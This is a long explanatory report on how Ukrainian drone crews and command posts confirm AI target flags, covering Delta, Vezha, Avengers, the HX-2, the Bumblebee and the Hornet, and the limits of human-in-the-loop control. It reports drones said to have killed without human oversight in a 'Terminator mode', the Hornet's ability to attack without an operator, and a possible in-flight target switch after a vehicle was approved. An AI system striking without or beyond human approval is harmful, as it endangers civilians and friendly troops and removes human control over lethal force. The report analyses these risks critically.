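# How Ukrainian drone units check and trust AI target alerts

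## What the alerts are and who receives them

Ukrainian drone units use image-recognition software that marks possible targets on live video. The software draws a frame around each one and labels it, for example as a vehicle or a person, and a soldier decides whether to treat it as a target. Volunteers built an early version in 2022 to pick out Russian equipment in footage from roadside cameras. Similar software now runs in command posts and on small attack drones. If soldiers don't catch a wrong mark, it can lead to a strike on a wreck, a decoy, a civilian car or Ukraine's own troops.

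A flag is any such mark, on video or on a map. An alert is a flag meant to catch someone's attention, for example with a change of colour or a sound. Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, describe both in the underground command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment, which they visited for The New York Times. Green frames marked Russian equipment, blue frames marked Ukrainian forces, and orange frames marked cases where the two were hard to tell apart. Then one frame flashed red for a Russian soldier running along a tree line. The reporters do not name the software that drew the frames or explain how it distinguished the two armies. Both armies drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so the colours may depend partly on known friendly positions, though this is a guess.

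Confirmation is a person's approval of a flagged object as a target. It can be one click after a glance. An independent check requires someone to test the flag against other evidence, such as their own reading of the image, a second drone or a map of friendly positions. A unit can truthfully report that a person confirmed every target even if it independently checked very few of them.

### Who does what in a drone unit

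Ukrainian drone crews serve either in companies inside the army's brigades or in separate drone formations. According to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, the brigades formed their first unmanned-systems assault companies at the start of 2023, and in June 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. The crews' basic jobs seem to be much the same in both kinds of unit.

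A reconnaissance crew flies a camera drone over its own stretch of the front, often for months. Vladyslav, who manages a reconnaissance drone project at the manufacturer TAF Industries, describes the routine in RBC-Ukraine's *Розробник БпЛА пояснив, як машинний зір знижує навантаження на операторів розвіддронів*. The crew looks for changes since the previous flight, such as fresh vehicle tracks or new trenches. By day the camera shows a lot of detail, but camouflage nets and terrain hide equipment well. At night the crew relies on thermal cameras, which show much less detail but make a running engine or a group of infantry stand out against cold ground. A warm shape at night is therefore easy to find but presumably harder to identify, which would make it harder to judge whether a label is right.

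An attack crew typically flies first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft, usually quadcopters, that a pilot steers through the drone's camera, often straight into the target. The pilot concentrates on the camera feed while a navigator follows the map, tracks the route and talks to the command post.

The command post receives video from many crews at once. Duty officers log what the crews find and pass targets to units that can strike them. In the bunker that Méheut and Konovalova visited, the officers sat behind dozens of screens, and one wore three headsets. Video analysts recheck footage for anything a tired crew may have missed and compare it with other intelligence. Larger teams also include engineers and electronic-warfare specialists.

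### Delta, Vezha and Avengers

Three pieces of software connect these people, and press reports often blur them together.

Delta is a shared map of the battlefield with a database behind it. Soldiers open it on a laptop, tablet or phone. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started it in 2016, and the Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In August 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered every level of command to use it, as Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU*.

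The Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* gives the most detailed public description of how Delta works with the other two. It was written by James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with Security Assistance Group–Ukraine. Each symbol on the map opens a record, which can hold an image or video, a classification, a location, a time, earlier sightings and the name or handle of whoever reported the object. Someone who doubts a symbol can look at the picture behind it and write to the crew that took it. This makes an independent check fairly easy, at least for people with a few minutes to spare, though they may not make one.

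Vezha ("tower") is Delta's video module. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*, it carries live drone footage to crews, artillery and command posts, and lets several people watch and annotate the same stream while talking over a voice link. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* cites a ministry count of more than 50,000 video streams a month from unmanned systems along the front, or about 1,700 a day. Nobody can watch them all, and each operator sees only a selection.

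Avengers is the recognition software that runs on those streams and produces the flags. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the Avengers team first trained its models on footage from stationary cameras along main roads. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine and free movement on the roads mostly stopped, those models became much less useful. Drone footage was harder to work with because the angle, resolution and object size kept changing. The team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, did better than one large model.

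When CSIS studied Avengers, human operators still did most of the classifying and logging. Live analysis helped rank videos by activity, so feeds over empty fields dropped down the list. The team reserved its slower after-the-fact analysis for difficult footage, such as low-resolution or high-altitude video, because computing power was scarce and people could interpret the clear video from low-flying drones. Andreasen, writing later, says the system inspects connected video continuously, so coverage has probably widened, but he adds that it looks mainly for vehicles and military equipment. The absence of alerts is therefore weak evidence that an area is empty, and even weaker evidence that no soldiers are there on foot.

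(Avengers Labs is a related but different thing: a platform on which companies train their own recognition models, using more than five million labelled frames, as described in OBOZ.UA's *Украина объединит две оборонные платформы для перехвата дронов*. Ministry statements sometimes use that name for the recognition software as well.)

### What appears on the screen

An object detector of this general kind takes a video frame and returns a list of candidates. Each has a box showing where the object is, a class label such as "tank" or "person", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers or users set a threshold, and the display shows only the boxes that score above it. If the software gives a shape under some trees a score of 0.6 for "vehicle", the operator sees a box when the threshold is 0.5 but not when it is 0.7. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses (targets that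 receive no flag) but more false alarms (flags where there is no target of that class). Raising it does the reverse, and no setting eliminates both. A score of 0.6 means a 60 percent chance of being right only if the developers have calibrated the scores on footage like the footage at hand, and a new season or type of camouflage can make that calibration inaccurate. The software processes thirty or more frames a second, so the box around an object that scores near the threshold may also appear and disappear as the drone moves. The ministry claims that Avengers finds 70 percent of enemy equipment visible in video but doesn't give the threshold, so it is unclear how many false alarms accompany that result.

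People see these boxes in two rather different settings. One is the command-post screen. Andreasen describes an operator watching thirty live feeds on a Vezha dashboard, chosen from a larger pool by unit and area. An alert flashes beside one feed because Avengers has detected a probable vehicle in another crew's video. The operator reviews it, classifies it only as far as the picture allows (perhaps just "car", perhaps "unknown") and publishes it to Delta. The operator has a map and colleagues nearby and can contact the crew flying the drone, but also has twenty-nine other feeds to watch.

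The other setting is the pilot's screen, which shows the view from one drone. There the recognition software runs on the drone itself or in its control station and needs no connection to Delta. TAF Industries sells an FPV drone, the Kolibri 10, with such a module. According to the company's description in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*, the software draws rectangles around possible targets, including some the pilot might otherwise miss, and the pilot confirms an attack. If the maker's account of its own product is right, checking an alert is awkward because alerts are most useful when the pilot has not spotted the target, and the pilot is already flying the weapon. Reconnaissance crews can also have boxes on their displays, but they are not flying the weapon.

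It is unclear how many attack pilots see such boxes. CSIS put Ukraine's purchases of AI-enhanced drones at 10,000 in 2024, when the country built nearly two million drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are now in use for strikes and sets a goal of equipping every front-line drone with such systems. But the ministry's description of the field covers navigation and terminal guidance as well as recognition, so the count does not show how many of these systems flag targets.

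### Flags and locks

Much of the reporting on "AI targeting" does not clearly distinguish flags from locks. A flag is a suggestion by software that an object of some class is present. A lock means that a drone follows a chosen patch of the image by itself until impact, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Software can do either without the other. Many drones that can lock do not recognise objects. The pilot picks out a vehicle by eye and places a marker on it, and the drone keeps that patch of pixels in the centre of its view. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) defines machine vision in roughly this way, as memorising an image of a target and following it, and says that the drones then in use could not tell targets apart independently.

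The two functions also fail differently. The same institute describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. The choice of target was sound, but the lock failed. In the opposite case, the software labels a burnt-out hull as a tank, the pilot accepts the label, and a working lock guides the drone into the wreck. Better tracking does not prevent this second error and may make it worse, because a drone that has lost its link will not respond if the pilot changes their mind.

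Some products run the functions in sequence. On the Kolibri 10, the software flags a target, the pilot confirms it, and the lock follows, all on one screen. The pilot's confirmation is then the only human judgment between the software's proposal and the drone's final approach.

### Names for the errors and for the human role

Psychologists and military researchers have names for the ways in which people misuse machine advice.

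Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst who would have called a dark smudge "unknown" calls it a vehicle because the software labeled it one. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this tendency as inappropriately handing over judgment to machines.

Relying too much on AI alerts produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a crew attacks a farmer's van that the software has labelled a military truck. An omission error is failing to notice or act because the software gave no alert. For example, an operator used to scanning for the boxes that mark targets misses a howitzer under netting because it has no box around it.

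Complacency is a decline in how closely people watch a system that is usually right. For example, a duty officer who has seen a few hundred correct flags stops opening the pictures behind them. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* calls something close to this "accept-and-forget thinking" and treats it as automation bias. The two overlap, but complacency concerns attention over time and can set in even when no flag has yet been wrong. Alert fatigue is slower or rarer response after many alerts, especially false ones, as when an operator barely glances at the fortieth flashing frame of a shift.

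Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is correct, or more reliable than the alternative. A pilot who once saw the software label a haystack as an armoured carrier might ignore its later alerts and fly past a real carrier it had marked. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) summarise earlier research as showing that people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise, which would make aversion plausible in a strike unit.

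A person who accepts a correct flag or rejects a false one shows neither bias nor aversion, so agreeing or disagreeing with the software is not enough for any of these terms to apply. Someone has to know what was actually on the ground to tell the cases apart, and a drone unit often does not find out.

A separate set of terms describes how much control a person has over the weapon. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's decision before it strikes. With a human on the loop, the system can strike by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets with no person deciding or supervising.

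Official Ukrainian usage follows the first of these definitions. In UNN's *The Ministry of Defense stated that AI saves up to 90%*, the ministry explains "human-in-the-loop" as leaving the final decision on a strike to a person. CSIS uses the term more loosely, applying it to operators who can override autonomous functions, which is closer to being on the loop. It also notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon. A drone that has locked onto a target and lost its radio link fits the scheme badly too, since a person chose the target but can no longer call the drone back. The scheme also doesn't distinguish a pilot who studies the image for ten seconds from one who accepts every alert, since both are in the loop.

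### Where the evidence comes from

Embedded reporting comes closest to showing the work as it happens, but Méheut and Konovalova saw only command posts that had agreed to receive them, and a reporter who spends a morning in a bunker cannot count rejected alerts. Interviews with commanders and crews cover longer periods, but they depend on memory and on what serving soldiers are willing to say. Andreasen observed the work first-hand, but he wrote his account to persuade the US Army to license Delta. Ministry and manufacturer statements are good evidence of official policy and of what a product should do, but much weaker evidence of how tired people use it.

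Published strike footage shows real outcomes, such as the Lancet's swerve, but the people who release it choose what to publish, and it rarely shows what the software displayed beforehand or what the crew said to each other. In laboratory experiments, researchers know which advice is false, so they can directly identify when subjects wrongly accept or reject advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, tested 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public, according to Defense One (2026). Such experiments do not test whether their results apply to a Ukrainian crew in its third year of war.

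## The steps from a flag to a strike

Ukraine's official rule is that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement, according to the Ministry of Defence's description of AI-equipped weapons. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, also says that a person makes the final decision, Euromaidan Press reports. He says that AI can automate parts of the sequence from spotting a target to striking it, but denies that Ukraine is developing fully autonomous weapons.

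The rule covers two decisions that may be made separately. Someone has to decide that an object is a target and that it should be attacked. A pilot may do both with one click. In a command post, a duty officer may decide that a shape on the video is a Russian soldier, and a few minutes later a drone crew from another unit, looking at a different picture, may decide to attack him. The ministry's "human operator" could be either the officer or the crew.

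"Final" is also ambiguous. When a locked drone loses its link, the operator has already made the last human decision, but the situation on the ground can still change before impact. A soldier could plausibly drop his rifle and raise his hands in that time. CSIS opens its study by quoting a captured Russian who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. A surrender can stop an attack only if someone is watching and still has a working link, so it matters when a person can last call off a strike, as well as who approves it.

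### What the operator has to check

Neither the ministry's statement nor Tsvok's remarks specify what the operator must look at before deciding, for how long, or whether a second source must confirm the target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which Ukraine is a party, does require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. What is feasible varies a lot, since an officer in a bunker can open a map and message another crew, while a pilot whose drone is a few seconds from a truck can do very little.

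*Guidelines & Key Issues* (2026), published by the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, contains practical rules for planning, conducting and assessing operations with unmanned systems, and a separate chapter on controlling autonomous ones. These are guidelines on complying with humanitarian law, so they are not evidence of what Ukrainian commanders order their crews to check.

The Ukrainian edition of Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025) cites a Ukrainian military doctrine of January 2024 for its definition of an unmanned system. It defines an autonomous system as one that, once activated, can detect, identify, select and strike targets without further human involvement. By that definition, a drone with these abilities would count as autonomous even if its crew approved every strike. Tsvok's two assurances are therefore separate claims, because a person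 could make every final decision even if Ukraine were building weapons that are autonomous in this sense.

The Lieber Institute's legal commentary *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) calls the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim, made public on 10 June 2026, that Ukrainian forces tested such drones near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without any human oversight after someone switched them to a "Terminator mode". The journal treats this as unconfirmed. Even if it happened, one test two years ago would be weak evidence of how crews work now, but it would mean that Ukrainian forces have let drones kill without a human decision at least once.

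### From a red frame to three drones

In the command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment, Méheut and Konovalova saw a frame on the video turn red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates in a computer, and the software placed a diamond-shaped marker on the shared battlefield map, where every nearby unit could see it. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed. The duty officer sent the strike location and a video of the attack to drone teams in two other units so that they could try. The reporters don't say whether either team hit him.

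In this sequence, the officer confirmed the flag by logging the coordinates, which marked the soldier as a target on the map of every unit nearby. Until then, the flag had appeared only on the screens in one bunker. The officer could have rejected it by doing nothing. Such a rejection probably leaves no trace on the map, since the officer's entry creates the marker.

Andreasen, writing for the Modern War Institute, says an officer who has doubts can also publish the object as "unknown", and intelligence teams can correct or refine the entry later. This lets the officer warn nearby units without claiming that the object is an enemy. It only works as a safeguard if crews who see "unknown" on the map hold back until someone has refined the entry, and Andreasen doesn't describe a rule requiring that.

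Méheut and Konovalova leave out most of what a reader would need to judge the confirmation. They don't report how long anyone looked at the running man before the officer logged him, or whether anyone compared his position with a map of Ukrainian troops, which would have been an independent check and perhaps a quick one. The ministry says the machine takes 2.2 seconds to detect one piece of equipment, but there is no equivalent figure for the person's part of the work.

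It is also unclear who approved the launch. In Andreasen's version, there may be no separate approval for each strike. Commanders set the priorities, boundaries and restrictions in advance, and the local commander delegates the authority to act. A crew that sees a valid target on the map in its own area can then attack with whatever weapon is available. The person who published the object would be the last one to judge it from the original video, unless the strike crew opens the record behind the marker or messages the people who reported it. Andreasen doesn't say how often crews do either while a target is getting away.

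The pilots also see the scene for themselves when they arrive. In this case, each pilot had to find the soldier again through the drone's camera, because a man running at 10 kilometres an hour covers roughly 170 metres a minute and would have been well away from the logged coordinates by the time a drone reached them. This required a second human look at the scene, which a howitzer that hadn't moved would not have needed. But the pilot was searching for a soldier whom someone else had already identified as Russian, and a different man in the same tree line could have fitted the description. Nothing suggests that this happened here, though one would expect the same weakness in any handover of a moving target. Andreasen similarly warns that a stale coordinate, a weak identification or a poor handoff can send a drone that works perfectly to the wrong place.

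After the miss, the duty officer sent the two other teams a video as well as a marker, so they could judge the figure for themselves. But a video of one crew attacking a man is an odd starting point for asking whether he should be attacked. The map's record of past strikes has a similar limit. Another officer showed the reporters a red diamond that stood for a Russian howitzer, and clicking on it opened a tab with the date of the first sighting, the number of attacks and the units that had made them. The record is meant to stop the next unit from hitting something already disabled or repeating tactics that failed. It should be good for that, but it is a weaker guide to whether the object was a howitzer in the first place, because several attacks can all go back to one mistaken sighting and still look like agreement among several units.

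The pilots could probably have called off the strike on the running soldier until the last second or so, if they were flying by hand and the radio link held. Andreasen says many experienced pilots prefer to fly the final attack themselves. A pilot doing so can turn away if the figure turns out to be Ukrainian or is surrendering. If the drone was following a lock, the pilot could intervene only while the link lasted. The duty officer could also have called the crews to stop them, but passing a message through another person takes longer. Méheut and Konovalova don't say which kind of control the pilots were using.

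### Approving a target on the drone's own screen

With the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, one crew carries out this sequence in more or less one action. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) follows a crew near Pokrovsk tasked with destroying Russian supply routes. A technician and an electrician assemble and launch the drone outdoors, while a pilot and a navigator work in a shelter. The pilot, who commands the crew and uses the call sign Black, says they normally fly toward a target that a reconnaissance crew has shown them. The HX-2 can also identify targets itself. Once the pilot confirms the target the software has selected, the drone continues autonomously.

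The pilot confirms the target with the same click in both kinds of mission, but the evidence differs. If a reconnaissance crew has already found a truck and the HX-2 then flags a truck in the same place, the pilot has two sources that agree, one of which didn't depend on the software. If the HX-2 finds the truck by itself, the pilot has only the video from the drone that is about to attack, with the software's choice already marked on it. A log that recorded only "pilot confirmed" would not distinguish between the two cases.

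Black also notes that in either case the pilot has to judge whether the target has already been destroyed, because the HX-2 can't tell. The software may correctly recognise a truck that burnt out a week ago and isn't worth attacking. The pilot has to look for missing wheels or a scorched cab, or rely on a nearby reconnaissance crew that knows the history of that stretch of road.

DW doesn't report whether the pilot can cancel after confirming. Black says that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare, so a cancel command might not get through even if the system offers one. It is safest to treat confirmation as the last point at which the crew can reliably call off the strike. Before that, the crew can abandon the mission, as it did on the day DW visited. The motor failed to start at first, clouds came in after the launch, and the pilot had trouble navigating. The reporter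 therefore never saw anyone confirm a target. The crew hit a truck on its next deployment, without the reporter present, and afterwards showed DW a reconnaissance drone's video of the hit. Such a video can't show what the pilot saw on the monitor beforehand, so DW's account of the confirmation step seems to rest largely on the crew's description.

Strike videos from the Dobropillia area, published by Azov, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard, show how operators approve an attack. The German newspaper Bild analysed the videos, and benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* relays its findings. The software puts green boxes around potential targets and purple boxes around "pre-recognized" ones. When the operator approves an attack with the cursor, the box turns red. The system can track several targets at once, and the operator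 can set priorities among them.

It isn't clear what "pre-recognized" means. Green may mark objects that the software has detected as vehicle-like, and purple those it has also classified. Alternatively, purple may mark objects that match a list loaded before the flight. If purple means that the software is more confident, it effectively advises the operator which box to click, but if it means only that the type is on the list, the operator learns little about how likely the label is to be right.

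An operator who sees several boxes on the screen may also pick the best-looking one without asking whether any of them should be hit, a question that comes more naturally when there is only one box. This is an inference from the layout of the interface, and nobody in Bild's account reports having made that mistake.

A Ukrainian source involved in deploying such drones told Bild that the footage is authentic and shows real AI, "insofar as one can call it that". He said that specialists prefer the term "advanced computer vision". The unit that made the videos also selected them, and a military press office would be unlikely to publish one in which an operator moved the cursor over a purple box, looked again and decided against approving the target. The videos show that the interface has an approval step, but not how carefully operators check a target before approving it. Bild doesn't report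 whether an operator can undo the approval once the box is red.

By contrast, the crew picks the target for the Bumblebee, a small attack drone from a venture backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times, reports that the Bumblebee can be pointed at a target and that drones of this general kind sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack by themselves. If a crew uses it this way, there is no flag to accept, because people have already found the building or vehicle and the software guides the drone to it.

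"Confirmation" then means roughly "we agree that this is the place we were looking for". The crew can still be wrong, for example by choosing the neighbouring house. But that error doesn't start with a machine's suggestion, so better recognition software wouldn't prevent it and automation bias wouldn't explain it.

### The Hornet

The official rule is most in doubt for the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone. Its maker is Perennial Autonomy, an American company that Schmidt founded and that also produces the Bumblebee. Ukrainian units use the Hornet against trucks, fuel tankers and trains far behind the front. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who says that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 of them at targets inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day. The same source says that most of the strikes used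 AI guidance and targeting. This could mean either that an operator chose each target by clicking on a box or that the drone attacked whatever it recognised.

The fullest account of the procedure is Altman's (2026) interview with an anonymous officer in the Azov corps's unmanned systems department, *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Before the launch, commanders select a road, divide it into sections and assign one to each unit. Intelligence staff also give priorities, such as a certain type of vehicle carrying a certain type of cargo. The unit then sends drones to its section in what the officer calls hunting mode. Both the AI tools and the operator take part in selecting targets.

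*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) describes the flight, based on Russian examinations of wreckage and on published reports. The drone usually follows a transport route, flying up to 200 metres high. When the software identifies objects, on-screen prompts show the operator the type of each one, and the operator decides which to attack. The drone's cameras let it acquire a target from about 300 to 500 metres away, and it can then dive by itself.

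The Hornet cruises at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour and can reach 200 in a dive. Crossing 300 to 500 metres at those speeds takes about 5 to 18 seconds. An operator who notices something wrong after the lock has that long to react, if the link still works and the system accepts a cancel command. Shumlianskyi doesn't mention such a command. The operator may also have to choose the target quickly. If the software identifies vehicles only at about the distance where it can lock onto them, the prompt will appear only seconds before the drone has to dive or fly past. A fixed-wing drone can circle back, though, and another drone can watch in the meantime. The Azov officer mentions a video in which one drone observes the target while another hits it.

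So far this is much like the HX-2, but the officer says that in autonomous mode the Hornet can also recognise a target's type and engage it without the operator. Altman asked him whether a person was in the loop. He replied that a person "usually" takes the final decision, because the unit doesn't want to rely too much on AI. He added that the whole process can run without human involvement if necessary, but the unit's policy is that the operator alone should decide.

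"Usually" and "exclusively" are not quite consistent, and he never explains what would make it necessary to do without the operator. The most natural reading is that operator approval is the unit's policy and normal practice, and that any exceptions are left to someone's judgment. He spoke anonymously but still as a member of a unit with a reputation to protect, so his admission about what the drone can do is more convincing than his assurance about how the unit uses it.

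At least one outside analyst describes the drone without mentioning an operator. In an Anadolu report on interviews given to the BBC, Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones toward a rough target area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026). This doesn't contradict the officer, since Brown is describing what Ukraine can do and the officer what his unit's policy allows. The ministry's description also leaves the operator's role open. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports the ministry as saying that AI lets such drones identify targets during the final phase of flight and avoid disruption by electronic warfare. If the drone identifies targets that late, and jamming is bad enough that it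 needs AI to cope, it is unclear how the operator's approval reaches it.

Whether an operator can follow the policy depends mostly on the link. The Azov corps has fitted its longer-range Hornets with Starlink and other communication systems that the officer wouldn't name. This probably lets operators confirm targets on live video at distances where an ordinary radio link would fail. Nobody has publicly described what a Hornet does if it loses the link after finding a truck but before anyone has approved the attack. It could fly on along the road, crash, or attack, and knowing how it is set would be better evidence of whether a person always decides than policy statements are. Shumlianskyi reports that the drone has a programmable self-destruction mode. A unit could conceivably set it to destroy itself when no approval arrives, but he doesn't say whether units use the mode this way.

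If a Hornet does attack without approval, people have still chosen the road, the hours and the types of vehicle. The Lieber Institute's commentary proposes that the law should place human responsibility in the selection of the drone's program and the designation of areas on a map, rather than in individual targeting episodes. The proposal has some merit because commanders have far more time and intelligence when they plan a mission than an operator has when a prompt appears, and a careful decision about a road may be worth more than a rushed decision to approve a strike on a truck.

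A person who approves a road for strikes hasn't seen the truck that is later hit. The Azov officer's example route runs from Rostov through Mariupol to Donetsk, and civilians live along it. A correct "truck" label doesn't show that the truck belongs to the Russian army, and the cargo that the intelligence staff asked for usually isn't visible on camera. An operator watching live video might notice a bakery's logo or a family climbing out. If nobody watches, the strike's lawfulness depends on how confident the planners could be that nearly every truck on that road at that hour would be military. That may be true of some roads at night. Calling both this judgment and the confirmation of a target "human control" hides the difference between them.

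Sergey Sumlenny, director of the European Resilience Initiative Center in Berlin, told Bild that Ukraine was not using fully automatic strike missions, because the front line is too chaotic and the drones might hit friendly equipment. This is a good reason to keep an operator involved near the front, but it is much weaker 100 kilometres behind Russian lines, where the Hornet does much of its work. There are hardly any Ukrainian vehicles there to hit by mistake, but civilians are still in danger.

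Shumlianskyi also describes cases in which a Hornet reportedly changed its target in flight and attacked infantry. He takes this to mean that mobile fire teams may also be on the list of priority targets. Alternatively, the operator may have noticed the soldiers and chosen them instead. If the software made the change after an operator had approved a vehicle, the drone struck something the operator hadn't approved. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, because it comes from the Russian side, which can see where a drone goes but not what its operator clicked.

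### Red, green and purple

The colours differ from screen to screen, and red doesn't always mean that an attack has been approved. In the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, green marked Russian equipment, and the red frame appeared around a Russian soldier before anyone had made a decision. In the Azov footage, green marks a potential target and red means that the operator has approved an attack. On the shared map, a red diamond marked a Russian howitzer that several units might already have attacked.

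A soldier who moved from flying Azov's drones to watching video in the command post might therefore take a red frame as a sign that someone had already approved the target. Confusion would be more likely if drone video reached the command post with the drone's own boxes still on it, because two colour schemes could then appear on one screen. Andreasen doesn't say whether those boxes stay on the video when it enters Vezha. The risk of confusion is an inference. No source reports an error caused by mixing up colours, and duty officers and pilots may rarely swap jobs.

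A difference in colour coding may matter more. The regiment's screens frame Ukrainian forces in blue and doubtful cases in orange, but Bild mentions nothing similar in its description of the Azov interface. If that interface has no such marking, a Ukrainian vehicle near Dobropillia could appear in the same green box as a Russian one, and the operator would need a map or a radio to tell them apart. On the regiment's screens, the duty officer can at least see from an orange frame that the software couldn't classify the target.

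### The cases compared

The last column is partly inference, because none of the reports describes a procedure for calling off a strike.

| Case | Who or what proposes the target | Who confirms it | On what evidence | Last point of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command post, First Separate Assault Regiment (Méheut and Konovalova) | Software, with a red frame on live video | A duty officer, by logging coordinates; each pilot then has to find the soldier again | Live video, with a shared map at hand; viewing time and any cross-check unreported | Just before impact if the pilot flies by hand and the link holds; loss of the link if the drone is following a lock |
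| HX-2 (DW) | A reconnaissance crew, or the drone's software | The pilot | The drone's video, plus the reconnaissance crew's sighting if there was one | The pilot's confirmation; any later cancellation is unreported |
| Azov footage (benborges.xyz, relaying Bild) | Software, with green and purple boxes | The operator, with the cursor | The drone's video, sometimes with several boxes at once | The operator's approval; unclear once the box is red |
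| Bumblebee, pointed by its crew (Newser) | The crew | The crew | The crew's own identification of the target | Release to the drone's own guidance, or possibly later while the link lasts |
| Hornet with an operator deciding (Altman; Shumlianskyi) | Software, with prompts giving the type of target | The operator | The drone's video and intelligence priorities for the road | The lock, or possibly a few seconds later if the link holds |
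| Hornet without an operator deciding (possible according to the Azov officer; no confirmed case) | Software | Nobody for the individual vehicle; people choose the road and target types before launch | Intelligence about the road, with no human view of the vehicle | Launch, or loss of the link if there is one |

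## Why crews trust or doubt the tools

The Azov officer told Altman that an operator usually makes the final decision because his unit doesn't want to rely too much on AI. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who wrote CSIS's study of autonomous warfare, has heard similar doubts elsewhere in the armed forces. In early 2025 she told Nover that every branch she had spoken with, from deep-strike units to those at the front, said it didn't trust the technology yet (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

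Soldiers who say they trust or doubt "the technology" often don't say which part they mean, and reporters tend to call all of it AI. A pilot may trust a target lock to follow a truck through jamming but not trust the software that identified it as a truck. A duty officer may doubt both and still depend on Delta's map all day.

### Trees, puddles and uniforms

The most specific complaints about recognition come from Heorhii Volkov, who commands Yasni Ochi ("Clear Eyes"), a drone unit of the Khartiia brigade in the Kharkiv sector. In an interview for the Washington research institute CEPA, apparently from the second half of 2025, he said that AI-assisted targeting often fails in cluttered surroundings, such as among trees, and sometimes mistakes puddles with a metallic glint for vehicles, so operators have to double-check automatic locks.

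Both errors are plausible for software that learns from pictures. From a few hundred metres up, a car and a puddle in low sun can both look like a small bright patch with hard edges. Branches break up the outline that the software would otherwise match. A person can also notice that the puddle lies in a wheel rut, casts no shadow and changes brightness as the drone moves. Volkov doesn't say how his operators double-check, or how often they find a mistake.

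He says more bluntly in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, which seems to date from the same period, that the technology "isn't ready yet" and is most useful when a target is already burning and clearly visible. By then someone has found the vehicle and only has to decide whether it needs another hit. The HX-2's pilot said the software can't judge that.

The two articles also seem to describe the same operation, in which Volkov's team saw Russian soldiers leave a tree line and sent long-range drones after a vehicle. CEPA reports that the drone kept its lock on the target despite a poor link, then dived. Euromaidan Press reports that the team switched on the AI only after the first hit. If both articles describe the same strike, CEPA's readers would credit the software with a hit that a pilot may have flown by hand. Volkov's account of the puddles is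 also one commander's testimony, although two publications carried it.

Bondar reports that in at least one case, recognition software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. The mistake killed nobody, but the people who saw it concluded that they couldn't delegate such decisions to a machine. She adds that mistakes and false positives were still far too common to let a drone find and attack targets alone. But she also says the software can help classify objects, so the branches mainly distrusted software that acts without a person.

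She later told the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that recognition software could tell a tank from a human but couldn't reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. One reason was that most of Ukraine's footage came from cheap analogue cameras. Unless recognition has since improved, the colours that distinguish the two armies on the First Separate Assault Regiment's screens must be based partly on something other than the image. Soldiers would want to know this when deciding how far to trust a red frame.

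Vadym, whose company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people, told the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that the guns have no automatic firing option because both armies may be wearing the same uniform. The company could enable the feature but wants more feedback from ground forces first. His caution is more convincing than most makers' statements because he is describing something his product doesn't do. The same problem arises with drone cameras, which view soldiers from farther away than ground guns do.

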